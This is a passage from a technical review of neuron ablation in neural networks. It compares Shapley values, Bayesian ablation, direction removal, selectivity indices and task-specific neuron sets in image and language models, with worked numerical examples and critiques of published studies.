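| Subset effect per unit of summed single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
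| Effect on the question used for selection, relative to the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on other questions, relative to the margin | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The full group was rarely necessary. A subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its members' individual effects, which indicates mild overlap. Few pairs interacted strongly. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets ranked in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98), but the groups had little effect on other questions.

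Alternative sets were more common when the model was less confident. Non-overlapping sets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, but the same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose removing each of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, removing any four changes the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven, and two sets of seven can't fit into a group of twelve without overlapping. Alternative sets can therefore exist even if no neuron backs up another.

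The small number of interactions doesn't show that backup is rare either, because Yavuz chose half of each group by measured single-neuron effects and half by gradient estimates, and a dormant backup neuron scores zero on both. Part of the groups' effect was also nonspecific, since copying activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by about 85 to 92%. The result does suggest a quick check. If the effects of a few random subsets match the sums of their members' single effects, Shapley values for that group will be close to the single-ablation effects and aren't worth computing.

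### Which combinations still work

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, reverse the usual question. Instead of asking how well a network performs after an ablation, they ask which neurons were probably on, given that it performed well. They give each combination of neurons a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its accuracy, and divide by the total so that the weights become probabilities. A combination with 95% accuracy counts about 20 times as much as one with 50%. Then

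importance of a neuron = 1 − entropy of whether it is on

A neuron's importance is 1 if it is on in every successful combination, and 0 if it is on in half of them, because it then makes no difference. A neuron that is off in every successful combination also has an importance of 1, because it does harm. Telling helpful neurons from harmful ones therefore requires the probability that the neuron is on in a successful combination.

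In the example, three combinations produce output 1: F alone, G alone, and both. If we weight them equally, F is on in two thirds of them, so its importance for output 1 is 0.08. Its importance for output 2 is 1. The row (0.08, 1) has a preference value of 0.61, whereas Shapley values give a preference value of 0.08, even though both methods consider every combination. Having a substitute sharply reduces a neuron's importance but only halves its Shapley value.

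Nam and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the features of 350 animals. It has 24 neurons that represent which of 36 kinds of feature to predict. Trying all 2²⁴ combinations (nearly 17 million) for every task took almost 100 GPU-hours. A second network that learned to propose successful combinations gave a close approximation with about 1% of that compute, but its errors were small and statistically significant. Interactions between neurons accounted for only 4.6% of the entropy, so the neurons worked mostly independently.

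Nam and colleagues measure how specific a neuron is to one task by calculating how much knowing its state reduces uncertainty about which task the network performed well. Single neurons reduced the uncertainty by about 4%, and whole combinations by 83%. They take this as evidence that each neuron takes part in many tasks. But the single-neuron score is low almost by design. Suppose a neuron is essential for one of 36 equally likely tasks and irrelevant to the others. It is on in all successful combinations for that task and in half of those for every other task, so its state reduces the uncertainty by less than 1%, even though a preference value computed from its effects would be 1. To score near 100%, it would have to ruin all the other tasks.

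### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

When many neurons contribute to the same feature, testing combinations of them can be impractical. An alternative is to remove what they have in common. If the output weights of several neurons partly point in one direction, we can subtract that part of the layer's output *y*. For a direction *d* of length 1,

new output = *y* − (*y* · *d*) *d*

If 100 neurons each add 0.1 along *d*, zeroing one lowers the total from 10 to 9.9, but this subtraction lowers it to 0.

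Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared removing one neuron's contribution with removing a whole direction from a layer's output in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some of the model's neurons compute explicit logical operations, such as "A and not B", which makes a few of them easy to interpret. One of these distinguishes common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing its contribution changed the loss by less than 0.001. Removing the whole direction for this distinction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

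Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions, because ablating single neurons understates the importance of features that many neurons share. The ratios are striking, but they don't show the absolute damage. A random direction is also an easy comparison, because the layer may write very little along it, and a random direction with equally large values would be a better control. When researchers ablate directions, each row of the effect matrix describes a direction instead of a neuron. A direction's preference value shows which outputs depend on a shared feature, but not the effect of deleting one of the neurons that contribute to it.

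### Averaging over badly damaged networks

The main objection to Shapley values is that they depend on networks that never run in practice. Neurons are switched on in a random order, and each is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. With 100 neurons, a given neuron is therefore switched on when fewer than half of the others are on in 50% of the orders, and when at least 90 of the others are on in only 10%.

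Ghorbani and Zou's shortcut suggests a partial reply. Adding one neuron to a network too damaged to have any accuracy usually doesn't help, so such networks contribute almost nothing to the average. But the Shapley values must still add up to the intact network's accuracy, so they come from networks that are damaged but beginning to work. Suppose a network of 100 neurons works only if at least 90 are on, so that removing up to ten neurons from the intact network has no effect. Each neuron still has a Shapley value of 0.01, all of it from the orders in which that neuron is the 90th added.

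The reply is even weaker for logits, because a badly damaged network still produces them, and they may not be small. Including them can hide a neuron's real preference. Suppose a neuron has effects of (8, 0, 0, 0) when at least half of the other neurons are on, but (4, 4, 4, 4) when fewer are on, because the rest of the network can no longer direct its signal to the right output. Its Shapley values are (6, 2, 2, 2), and its preference value falls from 1 to 0.10. Shapley analysis can therefore make a selective neuron look unselective because of damage elsewhere in the network. Single ablation has the opposite problem, since backup can make an unselective neuron look selective.

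How serious this is depends on the purpose. Effects in heavily damaged networks are relevant to an engineer who plans to prune half of the network, but keeping the damage small is better for explaining how the network normally runs. A researcher can look for backups by testing which neurons' effects grow when the neuron of interest is off, then compute Shapley values within that small group while leaving the rest of the network intact. For twelve neurons, this takes 4,096 runs per input, and no run removes more than twelve neurons. The single-ablation row is still worth reporting alongside the result because it shows the effect of removing only that neuron.

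## Whether a neuron's responses predict its effects

Ablating every neuron takes a separate run of the network for each neuron and input. For a layer of 5,000 neurons and 10,000 test images, that is 50 million runs. Recording what the neurons respond to takes only 10,000, because each run produces the activations of all the neurons. If a neuron's responses predicted its effects, researchers could skip most of the ablations and safely call a neuron that fires on beds a "bed neuron".

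### Two measures of what a neuron fires for

In 2018, researchers began to dispute this question using the *class selectivity index*, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted from neuroscience. The index applies the earlier formula for response selectivity (the difference between two mean activations, divided by their sum) to the class on which the neuron has its highest mean activation. It ranges from 0, for a neuron that is equally active on every class, to 1, for a neuron that fires on only one class.

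Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, proposed an alternative, *Kullback-Leibler selectivity*. They recorded only whether a neuron was on or off, and compared how often it was on for one class with how often it was on for all images:

divergence for class *y* = Σₜ P(*t* | *y*) log₂ [P(*t* | *y*) / P(*t*)], where *t* is "on" or "off"

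Kullback-Leibler selectivity = the largest divergence for any class

Averaging the divergences over the classes, instead of taking the largest, gives the mutual information between the neuron and the class, which measures how much the neuron's state reveals about the class in general.

The measures can disagree completely. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a neuron's activation is always 0 or 1:

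| The neuron fires on | Class selectivity | Kullback-Leibler selectivity (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Five classes | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine classes | 0.06 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

A neuron that fires on every class but one distinguishes that class as well as a neuron that fires only on that class. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the same for both neurons, but the class selectivity index puts them near opposite ends of its scale. Mutual information is highest for a neuron that fires on half the classes and is silent on the rest.

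### Overall damage and damage to one class

Morcos and colleagues compared class selectivity with the effects of ablation in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ResNet-50 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They zeroed one neuron or filter at a time and measured the change in loss on test images. They chose zero because fixing filters at their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, whereas zeroing did more damage in the language models described earlier.

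In the digit network, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095, where 1 would mean that both put the neurons in the same order. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and warned that studying such neurons to understand a network could be misleading.

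The loss they measured was an average over all classes, so it couldn't show whether a selective neuron mattered to its own class. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues examined the classes separately in two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet18. They agreed that single units hardly affect overall accuracy, which fell by less than 1% when they removed a unit from any of the three AlexNet layers they plotted. But removing a unit that fires on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last of these layers, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

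Noise exaggerates the largest of 365 changes, but one of Zhou and colleagues' controls accounts for this. They also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer, and the largest class losses were smaller than when they removed single units.

Both groups' findings can be true because gains in some classes can cancel losses in others. A neuron that pushes the network towards class 1 helps it to recognise class 1, but also leads it to mistake some other images for class 1. Removing the neuron corrects those mistakes. Here are three invented neurons in a network with four classes. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy, and negative numbers are gains:

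| Neuron | Class selectivity | Losses in the four classes | Overall loss | Largest loss | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | (20, −6, −7, −7) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Q | 0.5 | (12, 0, 0, −4) | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| R | 0.1 | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 |

More selective neurons have smaller overall losses but larger maximum losses. P has the highest impact score but would look useless in a study of overall accuracy. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, the gains were slight. Overall accuracy barely changed mainly because each unit mattered a lot to only a few of the hundreds of classes.

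Researchers still disagreed about how well selectivity predicts the largest loss. Zhou and colleagues described the correlation as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put its size at about 0.22 and called it relatively weak, because some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant. A correlation of that size is weak, since selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

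### Neurons in different layers and in pairs

Comparing neurons from different layers can also hide a relationship, because selectivity usually rises with depth while removing a neuron usually does less damage in later layers. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and their removal causes losses of 5 and 6 points, while two in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 and their removal causes losses of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron causes the larger loss, but the rank correlation across all four neurons is −0.6, an example of Simpson's paradox.

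Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in networks without convolutions. For each training method, they trained 50 networks on handwritten digits, 50 on pictures of clothing and 35 on CIFAR-10. They removed neurons cumulatively in order of their scores, because removing only one often had no visible effect. When they ranked all the neurons in a digit network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of the neurons with low mutual information were in the first layer, which supplies general features that the second layer combines. When they ranked neurons within each layer separately, those with high mutual information or high Kullback-Leibler selectivity generally mattered more.

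Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and found no relationship in the later ones. They trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations, and this may explain the difference. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained this way.

They also describe a case in which no measure of single neurons could work. Suppose an image belongs to one class if exactly one of two neurons is on, and to a second class otherwise. Knowing whether one of the neurons is on doesn't help predict the class, so each neuron's mutual information with the class is zero, but the two neurons together determine it.

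The opposite problem occurs when several informative neurons carry the same information. Each can then look unimportant when removed alone, as the discussion of backup explained. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network lost its ability to classify images, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance.

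In Meyes and colleagues' digit classifier, unit 12 matters for many digits and unit 19 mainly for the digit 1. More than half of all sixes were classified correctly with either unit removed alone but misclassified with both removed. Removing two units could also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

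The weights that lead into a neuron offer another way to predict its importance with little computation. Meyes and colleagues found that the more the distribution of a unit's incoming weights had changed during training, the more removing it lowered overall accuracy, and they confirmed this in 20 more networks with different random starting points. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights helped to predict both the overall loss and the largest class loss. But this sum is a single number, so it can't show which class removing the unit will harm.

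### Training networks to be less selective

An ablation shows what happens when a neuron goes missing from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, studied this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

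A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. These are the results of penalising it, where Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet:

| Network | Data | Class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
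| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% when α was 5.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron is selective but a weighted combination of them is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

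The experiment is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need highly selective neurons, and that ResNet18 did better with less selective ones. But it doesn't show what selective neurons do in networks that have learned them, because Leavitt and Morcos changed the neurons' responses and measured the whole network's accuracy, not the effects of single neurons. A neuron with unselective responses could still have most of its effect on one class.

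### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. Even if a probe can recognise bookcases from a group of neurons, the network may not use those neurons to recognise bookcases.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested this in four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the others. For each class and layer, they divided the neurons into 16 equal-sized groups by how much more they fired on that class than on others and by how active they were on average. They trained a probe on each group, then zeroed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

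Probes worked well on neurons that fired either much more or much less on the class than on other images. But removing the neurons that fired less on the class did not affect how well the network recognised it. Among the neurons that fired more, removing the most active group reduced recognition by far the most. Removing this group from one layer of AlexNet moved the right answer down the network's ranking by almost 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For pictures of the junco, a small bird, removing any one group from any layer moved it down by no more than 60 places. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups also had an effect.

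Zeroing a neuron changes its value by the size of its activation, so zeroing one that barely fires usually has little effect. The class selectivity index doesn't account for how active a neuron is, so a neuron that averages 0.01 on one class and 0 on all others gets a perfect score of 1.

Zeroing neurons also removes their constant contributions, so some of the damage may come from that rather than from losing information about the class. Hayne and colleagues also report the damage only for the class they used to sort the neurons, so we can't tell whether the same group mattered just as much to other classes.

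### Sound and language models

Researchers have compared neurons' responses with their effects in language models since at least 2019, and the results are mixed. Leavitt and Morcos describe one study in which ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones, and another in which ablating a neuron selective for sentiment had no clear effect on performance.

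*What Do Neurons Listen To?* measured how often each of the 36,864 neurons in a general-purpose audio model fired on each class of sound, and looked for neurons with low entropy across the classes. It found 22 neurons that were specific to both angry and happy speech. Zeroing them lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed accuracy for the other emotions only slightly, while zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

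In the music experiment, by contrast, zeroing the 26 neurons that the researchers found to be specific to both classical music and jazz raised accuracy on country and pop. They suggest that the model had been relying too heavily on these neurons and mislabelling some songs as a result. Zeroing random sets of neurons changed nothing. These sets were the same size but weren't matched for activity, so part of the difference between the chosen and random neurons in both experiments may come from how active the chosen neurons were.

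Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ranked the same neurons by their responses and by their effects in five language models. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of them. A "neuron" here is one number in the output of an attention head. To measure effects, the researchers zeroed a neuron and recorded how far the log probability of the right answer fell. To measure responses, they divided the neuron's activations into eight ranges and calculated how well the range distinguished these prompts from ordinary questions, such as sums:

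information gain = *H*(type of prompt) − average *H*(type of prompt, given the neuron's range)

The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads.

The agreement about heads is weaker evidence than it seems. Kadir and colleagues ranked only neurons in heads that had already passed an ablation test. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three models with a matching head, only one head had passed, so the two rankings had to agree on the head. The disagreement about neurons may also be less serious than it looks. If several neurons in a head carry nearly the same signal, small differences determine which one ranks first, and comparing the full rankings would be more informative than comparing only the top neurons.

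In Qwen3-8B, the activation of the neuron with the largest ablation effect only weakly distinguished prompts that asked for a domain name or address from other prompts. It scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while random neurons from the same head averaged 0.63. A neuron can therefore be the most important one in its head for producing the answer without clearly responding to the task.

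Even when both rankings put the same neuron first, its ability to distinguish prompts did not generalize to new data. In Qwen3.5-4B, that neuron distinguished the original prompts perfectly, but its score fell to 0.54 on internet records from another source and trivia questions.

### Measuring contributions instead of activations

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) replaces activations with estimates of each neuron's contribution to the output. For every image, it uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel of ResNet-50 raises or lowers the logit of the network's top answer. An active channel can lower that logit, which its activation alone would not show.

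Their method, CODEC, then trains a sparse autoencoder to look for groups of channels that contribute together. The autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct the channels' contributions for each image from a few recurring patterns, called modes. For comparison, the researchers also trained autoencoders on activations. For each ImageNet class, they found the mode most correlated with the class, removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random.

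The modes based on contributions gave more precise control, in that the researchers had to remove fewer channels to stop the network from recognising a class. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. When the researchers kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows but little else.

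Contribution modes also gave more precise control than activation modes in ViT-B, an image model that, like language models, is a transformer, although removing channels worked less well there overall than in ResNet-50. The researchers tested the vectors passed between the model's blocks. In the deeper half of the model, removing the channels in a class's activation mode hurt random other classes *more* than the class itself. Yet these modes correlated more strongly with the classes in deeper layers, so the channels that responded most clearly to a class were not the ones that helped the model recognise it. Melander and colleagues suggest that such channels may suppress the class they respond to, like the GPT-2 neurons that fire before years and lower the probability of years. The ViT-B test was small, with ten images per class in each of six rounds of ten target classes.

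Contributions take more computation than activations, but much less than ablating every channel. Computing them for 50,000 images at all 16 ResNet-50 layers studied took about four hours on one GPU, or 1.3 hours with a simpler version based on activation times gradient. The estimates cover only the network's top answer to each image, so they don't give a neuron's whole row of the effect matrix.

### How often the favourite class is the most affected one

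Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, removed units and measured their importance for particular classes. A unit's importance for a class was weakly related to its selectivity for that class, but the class it was most important for was rarely the one it was most selective for.

Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which of 365 kinds of place a network would lose the most accuracy on when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet, giving it each unit's selectivity for every kind of place, and tested it on the units of two other copies. It was right 38% of the time. Measures of how well a unit's activity matched visual concepts worked about as well, and combining several measures raised accuracy only to 39%.

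Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, so a neuron's responses contain a lot of information about its effects. The prediction was still wrong for about three units in five. Some of these errors may be due to noise, since two classes with similar losses can easily swap ranks with only 200 test images each. The classifier could also learn that units selective for one class tend to damage another, so the 38% is not the rate at which the favourite class was the most damaged. Together, this result and Martin's suggest that a neuron's favourite class is usually not the one it affects most, at least in image classifiers.

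Such mismatches can arise in an ordinary network. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on leopards and 1 on jaguars, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the right answer's lead over the other answers. With the neuron intact, the average lead is 10 for leopards and 0.5 for jaguars. Removing the neuron reduces the lead to 8 for leopards and −0.5 for jaguars, so the network misclassifies only jaguars, even though the neuron responds more strongly to leopards.

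A name based on a neuron's top inputs describes only its responses to the inputs researchers have tried. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* compares the neurons specific to each class in two collections of recordings. The neurons for "cough" in one collection overlapped more with the neurons for "dog" in the other than with those for coughing, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks. Calling them cough neurons would be misleading even as a description of what they respond to.

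Calling a unit a "waterfall neuron" also doesn't mean that removing it will make the network worse at recognising waterfalls. Researchers can easily test this for a single neuron, because running the test images once with the neuron ablated gives its effects on every class. When there are too many neurons to ablate, their responses can help researchers decide which to test first. But a shortlist of selective neurons would leave out neurons like R, which matters equally to every class, so researchers should also test some neurons chosen at random.

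## Measuring sets of neurons across many tasks in language models

A large language model has too many neurons to ablate one at a time on every task. The six models that Han and colleagues studied have between 1.3 and 2.5 million each, and there were 46 tasks to test. Researchers therefore ablate whole sets of neurons, so that each row of the effect matrix stands for a set and each column for a task, such as arithmetic or translation:

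1. Choose a source task and score every neuron's importance for it, usually with gradients.
2. Take the neurons at the top of the ranking, for example the highest 0.1%.
3. Ablate all of them while the model works on a target task, and record how far its accuracy falls.
4. Repeat for every pair of source and target tasks.

A selective set lowers accuracy on its own task and leaves the rest of its row close to zero. Some studies compare entries down a column instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a "specificity gap":

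specificity gap of task A = drop on A from ablating A's own set − average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' sets

Every term in the gap comes from A's column, so the gap can be large even if A's set harms every task. Suppose A's set lowers performance on all tasks by 30 points and every other set lowers performance on A by 5 points. The gap is 25 points, but the preference value of A's set is 0.

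### Four domains of tasks

Han and colleagues wanted to know whether language models use different parts for different kinds of task, as the human brain does. They sorted their tasks into four domains that depend on different brain networks: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and computer code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Every problem is paired with a slightly different one that has a different answer, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129.

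For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate the effect of setting each neuron to its value on the twin. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. Then they ran the other 45 tasks with these neurons set to their values on the twin of each problem. This produced 46 × 45 = 2,070 pairs of tasks.

Ablating a task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 points. The ratio of the two drops is 10.3 overall, but it varies a lot between domains.

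To turn these results into impact scores and preference values, we need one effect for each of the four domains. The published table gives only the average drop over all tasks outside the source domain, so suppose that each of the other three domains lost that average. The row for language is then (20.4, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46). Its impact score is 21.8, its shares are 0.937 and three times 0.021, their entropy is 0.44 bits, and the preference value is 1 − 0.44/2 = 0.78. The last column below shows how high the value would be if the same total side effect fell on a single domain:

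| Source domain | Drop in own domain | Average drop elsewhere | Ratio | Impact score | Preference value, even side effects | Preference value, side effects on one domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 | 21.8 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.01 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.14 | 3.9 | 28.4 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Social | 7.9 | 1.99 | 4.0 | 13.9 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

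When the side effects are equal across the other three domains, the preference value contains the same information as the ratio. If the ratio is *r*, the own domain's share is *r*/(*r* + 3) and each other domain's share is 1/(*r* + 3), so a higher ratio always means a higher preference value.

The impact score adds information that the ratio lacks. Physical and social neurons have almost the same ratio, but ablating the physical ones does twice as much damage. The preference value is also steadier than the ratio when side effects are tiny. If the average side effect of the language neurons were 0.3 points higher or lower, their ratio would be 27 or 128, while their preference value would be 0.69 or 0.90.

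As the two right-hand columns show, the published average is compatible with ablating physical neurons doing a little harm to everything or mostly harming social reasoning. Publishing the full four-by-four table would show which is true. The average also counts every task equally, so the 20 formal tasks make up more than half of "elsewhere" for the physical neurons.

The evidence for selective neurons is weaker for social tasks than for the other domains. The researchers tested each result by shuffling the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, and the difference between 7.9 and 1.99 points was not significant (p = 0.07). Social tasks also lost 3.7 points when the researchers ablated neurons from other domains, almost half of what they lost when the researchers ablated neurons from other social tasks.

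### How many neurons to ablate, and what to replace them with

The 0.1% cutoff is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with larger and smaller sets. Here are their average drops, with impact scores and preference values computed as before:

| Share of neurons ablated | Drop in own domain | Average drop elsewhere | Impact score | Preference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
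| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 47.6 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 92.9 | 0.08 |

As the set grows a hundredfold, its impact rises fivefold and most of its selectivity disappears. The neurons at the top of a ranking are mostly specific to the domain, while those further down matter to many tasks. In very large sets, selectivity also falls because accuracy can't drop below zero. Once accuracy on the source task reaches zero, ablating more neurons can only lower accuracy on the other tasks. If every task falls to zero, the row mainly reflects the model's original accuracy on each task.

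In one example from the paper, ablation looks more selective than it does in these numbers. The researchers asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model made grammatical errors but reached the right physical conclusions. When the top 5% of physical neurons were set to zero instead, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. The example covers only one question, and ablating 5% of the neurons had large side effects on the full set of tasks.

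The replacement value matters as much as the size of the set. In the same model, these are the results for the top 0.1% of language neurons:

| Replacement value | Drop in language | Average drop elsewhere | Impact score | Preference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the twin | 19.6 | 0.4 | 20.8 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.44 |

Like any value copied from another input, the twin's value can give later layers false information, so using it does more damage than removing the information. It also misses contributions that the neurons make equally on both inputs, so the results from setting the neurons to zero are more suitable for anyone planning to delete them.

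### Baselines and guessing

A task can lose only the accuracy it has, and some of that accuracy may come from guessing. One way to allow for both is to measure the fraction of above-chance accuracy that the ablation removes:

normalised drop = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − chance accuracy)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the normalised drop is 46% on questions with four options (30/65) and 75% on questions with two (30/40).

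If the intact model is already guessing on a task, ablation results on that task provide no information about its neurons, even after normalisation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, one language model answered 51% of a set of true-or-false logic questions correctly, and ablating any set of neurons had almost no effect on its performance.

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on seven tasks: Chinese, American and Swiss law, school mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation. They zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons for each task. In three models, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, this mostly harmed only the task used to choose the neurons.

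But two of these three models did badly on several tasks even when intact. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on everyday physics, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% on the same task. Its score rose to 23% when the researchers zeroed the neurons they had identified as important for the task, and to 39% when they zeroed random neurons. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models were giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. An accuracy of 0.8% can hardly fall, so a small drop on that task isn't evidence that an ablation left the model's ability intact.

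Scores far below chance can also result from how paired problems are scored. Han and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model got both twins right, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-2 scored between 3% and 9% on the three kinds of reasoning because it usually favoured the same answer for both twins. A model that loses the ability to tell the twins apart therefore falls to 0% on paired problems, rather than 25%.

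Reporting drops as fractions of the original score rather than in points can change which drop looks larger. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, studied two models that take images as well as text. They masked the top 1% of neurons for each of four tasks and reported the drops as percentages of the original scores. In one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking the captioning neurons lowered the captioning score by 19.8%, while masking the retrieval neurons lowered the score for matching images to text by 7.4%. The original scores were 0.129 and 0.933, so the absolute drops were 0.025 and 0.069, and the retrieval neurons had the larger effect.

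### Neurons that every task uses

In the other four models that Onami and colleagues tested, most sets were unselective. In the two Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons for one task sent accuracy on nearly all seven close to zero. The researchers then looked for neurons that were in the top 0.5% for every task:

| Model | Neurons in each set | Shared by all seven tasks | Selective before removing shared neurons? |
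|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 (0%) | Mostly |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) | No |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) | Mostly |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) | Mostly |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) | For two tasks |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) | For one task |

If the sets were random, we would expect them to share no neurons. When the researchers left the shared neurons intact and zeroed the rest of each set, accuracy fell mainly on the source task in all the models. In Qwen3-8B, sparing 316 of 5,529 neurons was enough to produce this effect.

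This is good evidence that a small group of general neurons caused most of the side effects, but the shared neurons are probably also among the highest-ranked in each set, so sparing them makes the ablation weaker as well as more selective. A fair control would spare the same number of equally high-ranked neurons that are not shared. The researchers also defined "shared" using the same seven tasks on which they measured side effects, so the ablation might still harm performance on an eighth task.

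Onami and colleagues' scoring method may have added to the sharing. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, which can give a high score on every task to a neuron whose value never changes. Han and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the difference between a neuron's values on the two twins, so a constant neuron scores zero. This may be one reason their sets were selective even though they removed no shared neurons.

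In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also found general neurons, but studied much smaller sets. They changed only 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of those they considered in a 7-billion-parameter model. Their tasks were recognising names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and common-sense reasoning. They looked for "good" neurons, which support a task, and "bad" ones, which hinder it. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

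Silencing good neurons and doubling the values of bad ones lowered LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy by an average of 51% relative to its original value. Doing the reverse raised it by 17%. Li and colleagues report the best of several mixtures of good and bad neurons, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Some neurons were in the sets for all four tasks, and changing them affected every task. After the researchers excluded these neurons, changing each set mainly affected its own task, although strengthening one task sometimes improved others.

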